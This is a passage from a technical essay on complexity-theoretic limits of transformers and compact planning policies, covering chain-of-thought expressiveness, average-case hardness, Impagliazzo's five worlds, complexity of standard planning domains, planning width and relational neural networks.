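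### Computation spread over many steps

A language model can get around the depth limit by writing down intermediate results, which is called chain of thought. After each forward pass, the model adds a word or symbol to its input and runs again. Every pass has the same depth, but the number of passes can grow. For the task with two chains, the model can write down each point as it reaches it.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that with a polynomial number of chain-of-thought steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. They cannot solve problems outside P because a polynomial number of steps, each taking polynomial time, takes polynomial time in total.

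The proof that transformers can solve every problem in P has a transformer simulate a Turing machine. Each symbol the transformer writes records one step of the machine, including its new internal state, what it wrote in its memory and which way it moved. To find what the machine reads next, the transformer adds up all the moves so far to get the current position, then looks back for the last thing written there.

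The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) collects results for other numbers of steps, which use slightly different idealised versions of the transformer:

| Steps for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
| --- | --- |
| None, or on the order of log n | Only problems in TC0 |
| On the order of n | Every problem solvable in linear time, and none that needs more than quadratic time |
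| Polynomial | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Everything that a Turing machine can solve |

In November 2026, *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* added that even a small increase in the number of steps lets transformers solve new problems. The benefit remains at low numerical precision. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Li and colleagues showed that with chain of thought, transformers with finite precision and a constant number of layers can solve serial problems that would otherwise need many more layers.

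A polynomial number of steps is enough to escape the depth limit, but not the theorem about compact policies. A compact transformer that writes a polynomial number of symbols before each action is still a compact policy that runs in polynomial time. To solve all the 3-SAT planning problems, the chain of thought has to grow faster than any polynomial, at least on the hardest formulas, unless P/poly contains NP. A transformer without a limit on its steps could run the constant-size planner or try every assignment, which takes about a million trials for 20 variables and about a trillion for 40.

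Longer chains of thought are just as useful for following arrows or solving equations as for comparing plans. If the conjectures are true, the theorems show that some problems need more run-time computation, but not that this computation has to be a search.

A transformer that could in principle carry out a procedure may also fail to learn it. The simulation of a Turing machine uses weights chosen by hand. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) reports a theorem by Kraus and colleagues about transformers that learn from short inputs and must then handle longer ones. In their model of learning, which assumes a finite set of symbols and a standard way of marking positions, transformers can learn to do this only for problems in TC0, even with chain of thought. On any problem outside TC0, the trained transformer fails at infinitely many input lengths. If this also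 applies to training in practice, a network that learned to search through small planning instances might not be able to search through larger ones. That would weaken Hubinger's claim that search generalises well.

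## How hard random and typical instances are

Even if every compact policy fails on some 3-SAT planning problem, a good one might still succeed on every task people give it. The theorem on compact policies guarantees only one failure at each of infinitely many sizes, so it doesn't limit what a particular network can do on tasks up to a given size. Other theorems establish frequent failures, but on instances designed for the proofs, which may have little in common with the tasks people want done.

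### One network and tasks of limited size

A fixed circuit can solve the smallest 3-SAT planning problems by exhaustive search. With n variables, an assignment makes exactly n^3 of the 8n^3 possible clauses false, because a clause is false only when each of its three places holds one of the n false literals. The assignment solves the instance if all n^3 of these clauses start out marked. A circuit can check this with about n^3 AND gates, and 2^n copies of the check cover every assignment. Turning the results into an action adds comparatively few gates.

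| Variables | Gates needed to check every assignment |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 million |
| 20 | 8 billion |
| 25 | 520 billion |
| 30 | 29 trillion |
| 40 | 70,000 trillion |

A circuit with a trillion gates can therefore solve every instance with up to 25 variables. A network with ten billion weights does about ten billion multiplications in one forward pass, and multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes a few hundred gates, so the network is larger than that circuit. Training might never find weights that solve all these instances, but the theorem does not rule them out. Algorithms better than exhaustive search would extend the range well past 25 variables, and the theorem gives no size at which they must fail.

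Even a proved lower bound can be weak at realistic sizes. According to Aaronson, Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP shows that computing the permanent of an n-by-n matrix requires an arithmetic circuit of size at least exp(c(log n)^(4/3)), for some constant c. This bound eventually exceeds every polynomial, but if c is 1, it stays below n^3 until n reaches about 530 billion. The best known circuits have size about 2^n, so the smallest possible circuit could be far larger than the bound.

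Fast algorithms can be equally irrelevant in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of OpenAI's subexponential satisfiability algorithm that achieves the stated running time tries every assignment on all inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. The algorithm therefore offers no improvement over exhaustive search for any formula that fits in a computer's memory.

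For some much harder problems, theorists have proved limits at specific input sizes. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved that a circuit needs at least 10^125 gates to decide the truth of every statement of up to 610 symbols in a certain logic of whole numbers. The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. Nobody has proved anything comparable for 3-SAT or STRIPS planning. To predict that a given network will fail on a given benchmark, one has to look at how the computation needed by the best known methods grows over the benchmark's range of problem sizes.

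### What "easy on average" means

A policy that fails on one instance in a billion is good enough for most purposes. Leonid Levin founded the theory of average-case complexity, which deals with such cases, in a paper whose journal version appeared in 1986. The theory studies a problem together with a distribution over its instances at each size. This distribution is usually "samplable", meaning that a fast randomised program can generate instances from it.

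Having an algorithm with a polynomial average running time is a poor definition of an easy problem, because the average depends too heavily on the machine. Suppose an algorithm takes n steps on most instances but 2^n steps on one instance in 2^n. For n = 50, the average is about 51 steps. On a slower type of computer that squares every running time, the average is about 10^15 steps, because the rare bad case now takes 2^100 steps.

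Levin therefore required only that the average of T^ε grow at most linearly with n, where T is the running time and ε is some constant above zero. Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, proved that this is equivalent to a more intuitive condition. The algorithm receives an instance and an allowed failure rate δ, and runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ. It never gives a wrong answer, but may answer "?" on at most a fraction δ of instances. Finding a hard instance by random sampling then takes at most polynomially less time than the algorithm needs to solve it.

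A weaker definition lets the algorithm give wrong answers on a fraction δ of instances without warning, which is closer to how a policy that usually works behaves. Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich constructed an oracle, an imaginary device that answers certain questions in a single step. With this oracle, every NP problem is easy in the weaker sense, but P/poly still does not contain NP. Therefore, no proof method that works equally well with every oracle can show that failures are common using only the assumption behind the theorem on compact policies.

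### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Impagliazzo described and named five possible worlds that differ in how hard NP problems are. To compare them, he imagined a Professor Grouse who wants to humiliate the young mathematician Gauss with problems Gauss cannot solve. Grouse must be able to show the class a correct answer afterwards, so he has to use NP problems.

| World | How hard NP problems are |
| --- | --- |
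| Algorithmica | All of them are easy, even in the worst case. |
| Heuristica | Hard instances exist, but every samplable distribution is easy on average. |
| Pessiland | Hard instances are easy to generate, but not together with their solutions. |
| Minicrypt | Hard instances are easy to generate together with their solutions, but public-key encryption is impossible. |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption is possible. |

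Limits on policies would matter less in Heuristica than in any of Impagliazzo's other worlds except Algorithmica. In Heuristica, the teacher Grouse might need a week to find a problem that his student Gauss could not solve in a day. No fast process, natural or artificial, could keep producing tasks that defeat good algorithms.

Impagliazzo doubted that Heuristica would be as comfortable as it sounds, because the time to solve a problem there may depend on the time it took to think the problem up. Suppose solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up, and each solution leads to the next problem. If the first problem took one hour to think up and two to solve, the second took three hours to think up, including the work on the first, and takes six more to solve. Each problem takes three times as long as the one before, so the eleventh takes 59,049 times as long as the first.

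His other example is circuit design. An algorithm in Heuristica could check most circuits for errors, but a designer cares about the smallest circuits, which are rare and might be the ones on which the algorithm fails. Tasks produced by earlier optimisation may be untypical in the same way.

Impagliazzo left out the possibility that an algorithm might be fast on inputs of one size and slow on inputs of another. People could then find themselves in a different world each time better technology led them to work with larger inputs.

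The fact that many people solve large NP problems every day does not show that the real world is Heuristica, as Fortnow explained in a post on Computational Complexity (2024). Heuristica requires NP problems to be easy on every samplable distribution, while secure cryptography requires some NP problems to be hard on some samplable distribution. If cryptography is secure, the NP problems that come up in practice may still be solvable, but Impagliazzo's definition does not cover that situation.

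Secure cryptography would also make hard planning instances easy to produce. For example, one can multiply two random 1,000-bit primes and write a 3-SAT formula whose satisfying assignments contain the digits of the two factors. The corresponding planning problem always has a plan, and whoever made it knows one. A policy that reached the goal would reveal the factors. If no small circuit can factor more than a tiny share of such numbers, every compact, fast policy fails on nearly all of these instances. Any other one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse on average, would also work.

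This argument assumes more than the theorem on compact policies does. Nobody has derived one-way functions from P ≠ NP. Such a derivation would exclude both Heuristica and Pessiland, and *A Meta-Complexity Characterization of Minimal Quantum Cryptography* (2025) calls it the field's "holy grail".

### Why hardness spreads in PSPACE

For PSPACE, worst-case hardness is enough to prove that failures are frequent. László Babai, Lance Fortnow, Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson published the method for proving this in 1993. It rewrites a problem as a polynomial and uses the fact that a few values of a polynomial determine all the others.

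Take the polynomial p(x, y) = x + y − xy from the Arthur–Merlin example, calculated modulo 101. Suppose a program computes it correctly at 99% of the 10,201 points, and someone wants to know p(1, 0), which may be one of the program's errors. The following steps avoid asking about that point:

1. Choose a random direction, say (7, 20), and take three steps from (1, 0), to the points (8, 20), (15, 40) and (22, 60).
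2. Ask the program for the values there. The correct ones are 70, 61 and 75.
3. Along a line, p has degree at most two, so its value at the starting point is three times the first value, minus three times the second, plus the third. This gives 210 − 183 + 75 = 102, which is 1 modulo 101.

Because the direction is random, each of the three points, taken alone, is equally likely to be almost anywhere, so the chance that the program is wrong at any of them is only about 3%. Repeating the procedure in other directions and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, so a program that is right at almost every point can be used to compute the answer reliably at every point.

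Interpolating a polynomial of degree 100 requires 101 points, so the program can be wrong at no more than about one point in 300. For PSPACE problems, the degree is polynomial in the input size. A machine with polynomial memory can evaluate the polynomial by adding up its terms one at a time, so the polynomial version of the problem is also in PSPACE. If small circuits could solve this version on all but a tiny fraction of inputs, small circuits could solve the original problem on every input.

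Allender and colleagues apply this to their game processes, in which a policy plays Merlin. Apart from very rare accidents, their sampling test errs only if the statement is true and the policy almost never wins. Each error therefore corresponds to a starting state from which the policy earns almost nothing. If P/poly does not contain PSPACE, there are processes in which every compact policy earns almost nothing from a noticeable fraction of starting states, at infinitely many sizes.

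That fraction might be only 1% or less, but a further step can raise it. Merlin must now prove that an odd number of 200 separate statements are true, instead of proving a single statement. If someone judges each statement correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, their combined verdict is right only 50.9% of the time. Andrew Yao's XOR lemma shows that small circuits cannot do much better, even when they look at all 200 statements together. About half of the combined claims are true, and nearly all of the errors are on these true claims. A compact policy for this version would therefore fail on more than 95% of the claims that Merlin could prove.

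The objection that the limits concern only the worst case therefore does not apply to the theorem for random environments. One can still object that the distribution is artificial, because its instances are random inputs to a polynomial that encodes a PSPACE problem, and no known task outside complexity theory resembles them.

### The barrier for NP

The polynomial method does not extend to NP, because the polynomial for a problem such as 3-SAT adds up the results for all assignments. Evaluating it means counting solutions, which is apparently much harder than finding one.

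*Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* (2025) defines a worst-case to average-case reduction as a way to use any program that solves a noticeable fraction of random instances of one problem to solve every instance of another. *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025) lists several problems with known reductions of this kind, including discrete logarithms, certain lattice problems and the permanent. None of the listed problems in NP is known to be NP-complete.

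Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow discovered in 1993 why NP-complete problems are different. Suppose a reduction turns any 3-SAT formula into a random question about some other NP problem, and the answer usually reveals whether the formula is satisfiable. Merlin could then convince Arthur that a formula is unsatisfiable:

1. Arthur runs the reduction 1,000 times and sends Merlin the resulting questions.
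2. Merlin answers them all, and proves each "yes" by giving a solution.
3. Arthur has a number as advice, the share of random questions whose true answer is "yes". If it is 60%, he expects about 600 such answers.

Merlin cannot turn a "no" into a "yes", because no solution exists. If he turns many "yes" answers into "no", the number of "yes" answers falls noticeably below 600. A few lies can pass as random variation, but not enough to change the overall verdict. Every unsatisfiable formula would therefore have a short proof that anyone with the right advice could check, which would collapse the polynomial hierarchy to its third level.

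Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan extended the argument to reductions whose questions may have a different distribution for each formula. Their result covers reductions that choose all their questions in advance and use nothing about the solver except its answers. A proof that NP is hard on average if it is hard in the worst case would have to work in some other way.

Shuichi Hirahara found reductions of another kind, which work only if the solver is a fast program. In 2021, Hirahara proved that if every problem in the polynomial hierarchy is easy on average, then every problem in the hierarchy can be solved in the worst case in 2^(O(n/log n)) time. For a 1,000-bit input, ignoring constants, this is about 2^100 steps instead of 2^1000. The result does not exclude Heuristica for the hierarchy, because that would require a polynomial time bound.

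Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, identified exactly what is missing. Their theorem is about recognising which strings have short programs that print them quickly. Suppose the string has 1,000 bits and the time limit is a million steps. There are two versions of the task:

- With a wide gap, an algorithm must distinguish strings that a short program can print within a million steps from strings that no program of about that length can print even in, for example, a trillion steps.
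- With a narrow gap, the longer limit is only slightly above the shorter one, for example two million steps.

The programs may also get immediate answers to questions from the hierarchy. Goldberg and colleagues showed that the hierarchy is easy on average exactly when the wide-gap version has a fast randomised algorithm, and easy in the worst case exactly when the narrow-gap version has one. Excluding Heuristica for the hierarchy therefore means proving that a fast algorithm for the wide-gap version implies one for the narrow-gap version. They also constructed an oracle with which only the wide-gap version is easy, so the proof would need methods that do not work with every oracle.

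AI-generated mathematics had not closed this gap by the time their paper appeared on October 15, 2026. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science from OpenAI's release that month, and none of the groups' titles concerns the average-case hardness of NP. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) wrote that nothing in the release brought P versus NP closer to resolution.

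### Random planning instances

Researchers can generate instances at random and measure how long programs take to solve them. For random 3-SAT, the difficulty depends on the number of clauses per variable. Formulas with far fewer than 4.27 clauses per variable are almost always satisfiable, and those with far more are almost always unsatisfiable. Good solvers are fast on both kinds and slowest on formulas near the 4.27 threshold.

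In 1996, Bylander studied random planning instances with a fixed number of facts and random preconditions and effects for each action. When there were few actions, usually no plan existed, and a simple check showed this because some part of the goal was not an effect of any action. When there were many actions, a simple hill-climbing program found a plan for most instances without any search. Such a program amounts to a compact reactive policy if it receives the list of actions as input. These methods did not solve the instances in between.

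In *Phase Transitions in Classical Planning* (2004), Rintanen examined that middle region and found a flaw in Bylander's model. If there are three actions per fact and each action has two effects, the chance that no action produces a particular part of the goal is about e^−3, or 5%. If the goal specifies all the facts, the chance that every part is an effect of some action is about 37% with 20 facts, 5% with 60 and practically zero with 1,000. Larger instances are thus unsolvable for this uninteresting reason unless the number of actions per fact also grows.

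Rintanen removed the flaw with two new models. In both, each action has three preconditions and two effects, and the goal is to reverse the value of every fact. For each fact, Model C includes at least one action that makes it true and at least one that makes it false. Model A also spreads the effects evenly, so about the same number of actions make each fact true or false.

| | Model C | Model A |
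| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions per fact where instances are hardest | About 2.5 | About 2 |
| Actions per fact where almost all instances have a plan | About 9 | Just over 6 |

For each ratio, Rintanen generated up to 50,000 instances with 20 facts each to find a few hundred that had plans, then ran three planners on those. Unlike in 3-SAT, the hardest ratio was not near the point where half of the instances are solvable. Typical instances were easy even at the hardest ratio. SP, which translates planning into satisfiability, had a median time of 0.2 seconds or less at every ratio, but it took more than ten minutes on two Model A instances.

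The difficulty increased sharply with instance size. FF, which guides its search with estimates of the distance to the goal, solved nearly all instances with 20 facts within ten minutes. With 40 facts, it solved at most 4.3% of the hardest Model A instances, and only about 90% of instances even at the easy ratio of 6. Rintanen's explanation is that FF has to go through states one by one when its estimates are misleading, while a satisfiability solver can rule out whole classes of states and plans at once.

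These experiments measure how long particular planners take, so they don't establish a lower bound on policy size. Each random instance also has its own actions, whereas the theorem's 3-SAT planning problems of a given size all share the same actions and goal. Random formulas with about 4.27 clauses per variable would be a closer test of compact policies.

### Random instances and real tasks

Rintanen conjectured that random instances might resemble the hard core of practical problems. Planners can remove much of a practical problem's structure, for example by treating interchangeable objects as one, and what remains may be an unstructured search problem. Some of his own observations count against this conjecture. Survey propagation, an algorithm designed for random satisfiability problems, is very weak on practical ones. The planner SP, however, did well on both random instances and standard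 benchmarks.

The theory does not show which distributions are realistic. Impagliazzo noted that the distributions that arise in practice are often hard to describe. Bogdanov and Trevisan acknowledged in their survey *Average-Case Complexity* that nobody had found the right techniques for applying the theory to natural problems and distributions. In *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025), Fortnow observed that good tools can often solve or approximate practical instances of NP-complete problems, so a proof of NP-completeness is now a reason to try other approaches instead of giving up.

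The complexity class of the general planning problem is an especially poor guide to how hard typical instances are. Planning in the STRIPS language is PSPACE-complete, but Bäckström and Jonsson (2011) point out in *All PSPACE-complete Planning Problems are Equal* that most benchmark problems are NP-complete or easier. One reason is that STRIPS can describe instances whose shortest plans are exponentially long, but many applications never produce such instances. Planning becomes NP-complete if the input includes a limit on plan length written in unary (one mark per allowed step), because the running time is then measured against a much longer input.

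Many standard benchmarks are easier still, because simple domain-specific programs solve them in polynomial time. In conference slides on his experiments, Rintanen argued that these benchmarks therefore show little about planners in general. Their designers had made them harder by adding packages and airplanes, until instances had 2,000 or more facts and 40,000 or more actions, whereas FF could not solve random instances with 40 facts.

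## Which standard planning domains have compact policies

Most standard planning domains that researchers have analysed have compact policies that reach the goal. In many of them, though, a compact policy that always follows a shortest plan can exist only if the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Reaching the goal at all tends to be hard when mistakes are irreversible or a resource such as fuel or free space is scarce.

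### Stacking blocks

In the blocks world, the rule for settled blocks is a compact policy, but it does not always find a shortest plan. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, identified the situations where this rule can lead to unnecessary moves and called them deadlocks.

Suppose block A is on block C and block D is on block E, and the goal is to have A on E and D on C. Neither A nor D can move to its goal position until the other has moved, so one of them has to go to the table first. The plan therefore takes three moves, although only two blocks are out of place.

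When many stacks interlock, moving one block to the table can break several deadlocks at once, so the choice of block matters. If there are m blocks and q of them are already settled, the shortest plan has m − q + r moves, where r is the smallest number of extra moves to the table needed to break every deadlock. Gupta and Nau proved that finding a shortest plan is NP-hard by a reduction from the feedback arc set problem, which is to find the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves a network without loops.

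A compact, fast policy that always followed a shortest plan would put NP in P/poly, because one could solve a feedback arc set problem by running the policy and counting its moves (at most two per block).

If there are no deadlocks, the rule always finds a shortest plan. It does so for the three-block example in Bylander's article, known as Sussman's anomaly. This example became a standard illustration of how achieving one goal can interfere with another, but Gupta and Nau showed that interactions of this type are easy to handle.

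Finding some plan stays easy even if only a limited number of blocks fit on the table. If the blocks also differ in size and none may be placed on a smaller one, the shortest plan can be exponentially long. The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle of this type, but it still has a simple policy.

### The competition domains

Since 1998, planning programs have competed on shared sets of problems at the International Planning Competitions. *Complexity results for standard benchmark domains in planning* (Helmert, 2003) analyses the domains of the first two competitions, and *New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks* (Helmert, 2006) covers those of the next two. The main results, assuming P ≠ NP, are as follows.

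| What is hard | Domains |
| --- | --- |
| Neither finding a plan nor finding a shortest one | Gripper (a robot carries balls between rooms), Schedule (machines paint and drill objects), PSR (restoring a power supply) |
| Only finding a shortest plan | Blocks world, Logistics (trucks and planes deliver packages), Grid, Depots, Driverlog, Rovers, Satellite, Zenotravel, simple versions of the lift domain Miconic-10 |
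| Finding any plan (NP-hard) | Mystery (deliveries with limited fuel), FreeCell (a solitaire card game), Pipesworld (pumping oil products through pipelines), the full version of Miconic-10 |
| Finding any plan (PSPACE-complete) | Airport (moving aircraft on the ground) |

PSR has a compact policy that follows a shortest plan. Some lines in a power network are faulty, and the goal is to supply every line that can get power without sending any through a faulty one. Helmert's algorithm amounts to this policy:

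1. If a faulty line is receiving power, wait. The circuit breakers that feed it then open automatically.
2. If a closed switch connects a faulty line to one that could be supplied, open it.
3. Otherwise, close any device that touches no faulty line and brings power to at least one more line.

A polynomial running time does not always make a policy practical. Helmert's algorithm for shortest plans in Schedule treats objects with the same current and required properties as interchangeable, so it only has to count the objects of each kind. But there are so many kinds that the bound on its running time is about n^614,400. Helmert acknowledges in his doctoral thesis, *Solving Planning Tasks in Theory and Practice* (2006), that the algorithm is not practical.

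In Logistics, a compact policy can deliver the packages one at a time. It takes the first undelivered package in some fixed order, finds a shortest plan for that package alone and returns the plan's first action. Each action brings the package one step closer to its destination, and delivered packages stay where they are, so the policy cannot loop forever the way the planner in the door and lamp example did. Helmert's thesis notes that greedy methods that achieve one goal at a time like this usually work in domains where a plan within some fixed multiple of the shortest length can be found in polynomial time.

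The resulting plan can be wasteful because one trip could have served several packages. Finding the best order is hard even with a single truck. If one package has to go from X to Y and another from Y to X, the truck must visit one of the two towns twice. *On the Complexity of Planning in Transportation Domains* (Helmert, 2001) uses a close relative of the feedback arc set problem to show that minimising such repeat visits is NP-hard.

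### Scarce resources and irreversible mistakes

Limited fuel makes it hard to find any delivery plan at all. In the Mystery domain, each town has a stock of fuel, and a truck uses one unit whenever it leaves. Suppose every town has one unit, and a single truck starts in a town that holds a package for each of the others. The truck can leave each town only once, so it can deliver everything only if some route visits every town exactly once. Deciding whether such a route exists is the Hamiltonian path problem, which is NP-complete.

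The argument about 3-SAT planning problems applies here too. With n towns, the truck needs n − 1 drives, and each of the n − 1 packages has to be loaded and unloaded, so a plan has 3n − 3 actions. If a compact, fast policy could take any road map as part of the state and complete the deliveries whenever possible, running it for 297 actions would solve the Hamiltonian path problem for 100 towns. Such policies for every n would put NP in P/poly.

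Helmert suggests in his thesis that a fuel limit has this effect because it restricts plan length, so finding any plan becomes much like finding a shortest one. A truck with unlimited fuel can come back from a wrong turn, but when fuel is limited, a wrong turn may use up a town's fuel and make the goal unreachable.

The full lift domain has similar dead ends, though it has no fuel. Some passengers may only enter certain floors, and the lift cannot stop at a floor that is forbidden to anyone inside. Letting the wrong person board can leave the lift unable to collect the others. In 2001, Helmert pointed out that the competition domains where finding any plan is NP-hard were exactly those where local search planners ran into dead ends they did not recognise.

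In Sokoban, a worker in a cramped warehouse has to push boxes onto storage squares. The worker can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so some moves are irreversible. For example, a box in a corner can never move again. *Sokoban is PSPACE-complete* (Culberson, 1997) shows how to build a puzzle that emulates a Turing machine with a finite tape and has a solution exactly when the machine accepts its input. The number of moves is roughly proportional to the number of steps the machine takes, so the solution can be exponentially long.

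If P/poly does not contain PSPACE, no compact, fast policy can recognise every unsolvable Sokoban position. Culberson's proof does not by itself rule out a compact policy that solves every solvable puzzle, because the puzzles it constructs emulate a machine and may leave the worker few choices. The puzzles people play are much less contrived than these, and trained networks solve many of them.

Helmert proved that planning in the Airport domain is PSPACE-complete even if aircraft can drive in both directions on every taxiway, so that no taxiing move is irreversible. Only one aircraft can occupy each segment of taxiway, and certain nearby segments must stay empty. Lack of space can force aircraft to shuffle back and forth so often that the shortest plan is exponentially long. Helmert also reports another PSPACE-complete construction where, as in Bylander's, at most one action is possible at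 any time, so the policy is trivial.

### Width

Helmert needed a separate proof for each domain. Width is a more general measure of how many facts a planner has to track together. Hubie Chen and Omer Giménez proposed a version in 2007, based on the number of state variables that must change before the planner achieves one more goal. If k changes are always enough, the planner only has to examine states that differ from the current one in at most k variables. With n variables there are roughly n^k such states, which is polynomial for a constant k.

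Lipovetzky and Geffner, in *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, introduced a different definition in 2012. It describes a chain of small sets of facts that leads to the goal:

- The first set is true in the initial state.
- Every shortest plan for one set becomes a shortest plan for the next when some single action is added.
- Every shortest plan for the last set is also a shortest plan for the goal.

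The width of an instance is the smallest w for which some chain has at most w facts in each set. An instance whose goal is already true has width 0.

Suppose a block with a pile on top of it has to be moved to the table. In this version of the blocks world, picking up and putting down a block are separate actions. The chain is "top block is clear", "hand holds the top block", "top block is on the table", "hand holds the next block" and so on. Each set in the chain contains one fact, so the width is 1, however high the pile is.

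*Computing Planning Width* (Song, Umboh and colleagues) gives an example that needs a pair of facts. A starts on B, B starts on C, and the goal is to have C on A. After moving A to the table, one can put B either on the table or on A, and both choices lead to "hand holds C" equally quickly. But if B is on A, C cannot go there next, so the chain has to include the pair "hand holds C" and "A is clear".

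Lipovetzky and Geffner's algorithm, IW(k), is a breadth-first search that discards a new state unless it contains some set of at most k facts that no earlier state contained. With ten blocks and a robot hand, there are 121 facts and 7,381 sets of one or two facts. IW(2) therefore keeps at most about 7,400 states, although there are nearly 59 million arrangements of the blocks.

If the instance has width k, the search still reaches the goal despite this pruning. It visits nearer states first, so it reaches the first state that contains a given set in the chain by a shortest plan for that set. IW(k) keeps this state, and one more action leads to the next set. For a constant k, the algorithm therefore finds a shortest plan in polynomial time. If the width is unknown, it can try k = 1, k = 2 and so on until it finds a plan.

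Lipovetzky and Geffner proved that the blocks world, Logistics and sliding-tile puzzles have width at most 2 when the goal is a single fact. This bound holds from any initial state, so a compact policy can run IW(2) in every state and take the first action of the shortest plan. Unlike the rule for settled blocks, this policy searches internally, but it needs only a polynomial amount of search. Bonet and Geffner's *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* relates bounded width to the existence of general optimal policies that small sets of facts can represent.

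To test more domains, Lipovetzky and Geffner split competition problems into 37,921 instances with one goal fact each. Averaged over 37 domains, IW(1) solved 37% of the instances, and IW(2) solved another 51%. In Sokoban, 27% of the instances needed k greater than 2. These values of k can underestimate the true width, because IW(k) sometimes finds a longer plan at a lower k. With limits of two hours and two gigabytes of memory, running IW(k) with successive values of k solved 34,627 instances, while ordinary breadth-first search solved 8,762.

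In the tests, IW(2) was enough to achieve each goal on its own in FreeCell and Mystery, although finding any plan is NP-hard in both domains. The difficulty comes from having to achieve several goals together. But any list of goals can be turned into a single goal by adding an action that requires all of them and produces a new fact. Results about single goals therefore depend on how the domain encodes its goals.

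Song and colleagues proved that deciding whether an instance has width at most k is PSPACE-complete if k is part of the input and coNP-complete if k is fixed. CoNP-completeness means that a "no" answer has a short proof and that the problem is as hard as proving a 3-SAT formula unsatisfiable.

### From goal regression to a network

*What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar idea to calculate how large a neural network has to be. A relational network stores a list of numbers for each object, each pair of objects, and possibly each larger group. It applies the same weights to every group of the same size, so one trained network can handle any number of objects. Graph neural networks and transformers can work this way.

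The network's depth is its number of layers, and its breadth is the number of objects in the largest groups it handles. With 50 objects, a layer of breadth 2 handles 2,500 pairs, and a layer of breadth 4 handles about 6.25 million groups of four. If the breadth is constant, each layer's size is polynomial in the number of objects.

Mao and colleagues turned goal regression, a method of planning backwards, into such networks. To achieve a goal, the planner finds an action that produces it and treats the action's preconditions as new goals. Suppose that A is on B and the goal is to clear B. The last action will be to lift A off B, which requires these conditions:

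1. A is on B.
2. A is clear.
3. The hand is empty.

Clearing A may leave a block in the hand, so the planner must empty the hand last. It must also keep A clear while doing this, or it might put the block back on A.

Regression width is the largest number of facts that the planner must preserve in this way. It is 1 for clearing a block. Suppose that shortest plans for the conditions, taken in order, always combine into a shortest plan for the goal. Then the planner needs time on the order of N^(k+1), where N is the number of facts and k is the regression width, and the problem's width in Lipovetzky and Geffner's sense is at most k + 1.

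Mao and colleagues give three ways to build the planner into a network:

| What the network tracks | Depth | Breadth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every set of subgoals that leads to the goal | Proportional to plan length | Grows with the largest set of subgoals |
| One subgoal and at most k facts to preserve | Proportional to plan length | k + 1 times the number of objects in a fact |
| The one subgoal that a selection rule picks | Proportional to the number of levels of subgoals | Number of objects in a fact, or more if the rule needs it |

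Facts in the blocks world mention at most two objects, so the method that tracks one subgoal and one preserved fact needs breadth 4. A selection rule can reduce the breadth to 2. The first two methods give a compact network only if plans have polynomial length. With a selection rule, the network's depth can be much smaller than the plan's length, just as the policy for the Towers of Hanoi chooses each move quickly even though the plan is very long.

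A selection rule must determine an action, an order for its conditions and any objects that the goal does not mention. Clearing B is easy because the object to lift is whatever is on B. The choice is harder when resources are limited. In Sokoban, several boxes may block the way to a square, and no simple rule determines the order in which to move them.

The results for six standard domains, each with a single goal fact, are as follows.

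| Domain | Facts to preserve | Breadth | Depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocks world | 1 | Constant | Grows |
| Logistics | 0 | Constant | Grows |
| Gripper | 0 | Constant | Constant |
| Rover | 0 | Constant | Grows |
| Elevator | 0 | Constant | Grows |
| Sokoban | No fixed number | Grows | Grows |

Gripper needs only a fixed number of layers because the robot can go directly from any room to any other. In domains where the number of layers grows, it usually grows in proportion to the number of objects, such as floors in Elevator. If the plan doesn't have to be optimal, a network can handle several goals in Logistics, Gripper, Rover and Elevator by achieving them one at a time.

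The table shows which networks are large enough for this method, so it does not prove that smaller ones must fail. The Sokoban entry means that the method gives no network of constant breadth. Mao and colleagues therefore write that a small policy circuit "may not exist" when resources such as free space are limited.

### Training networks of different depths

Mao and colleagues also trained relational networks by reinforcement learning, on problems with about ten objects, and tested them with up to 50. All the networks had breadth 2. There were three tasks:

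- In Assembly3, the network has to pick three objects of different types that match each other. Only one combination works, and checking whether an object belongs to it takes two steps of regression.
- In a simplified Logistics, a truck has to find its way to a target city. Most roads lead one way, so a wrong turn can be irreversible.
- In the blocks task, the network has to clear a given block.

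The table gives success rates for the first two tasks and average plan lengths for the blocks task, where every network always succeeded. The number of objects is n.

| Task | Layers | n = 10 | n = 30 | n = 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assembly3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.0 |
| Assembly3 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Logistics | 3 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Logistics | n/5 + 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Blocks (plan length) | 3 | 2.9 | 10.2 | 15.7 |
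| Blocks (plan length) | n/10 + 3 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.5 |

In Assembly3, adding a second layer took the network from failure to perfect generalisation. In Logistics, both networks have three layers when there are ten cities. With 50 cities, the growing network has 11 layers because it applies the same layer more times. This increases the run-time computation but not the number of weights, much as Chapman's block-stacking program reused its 152 gates.

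Poor choices matter less in the blocks task than in Logistics because moving randomly chosen clear blocks to the table eventually uncovers any block. The three-layer network therefore still succeeds, but with 50 blocks its plans are more than four times as long.

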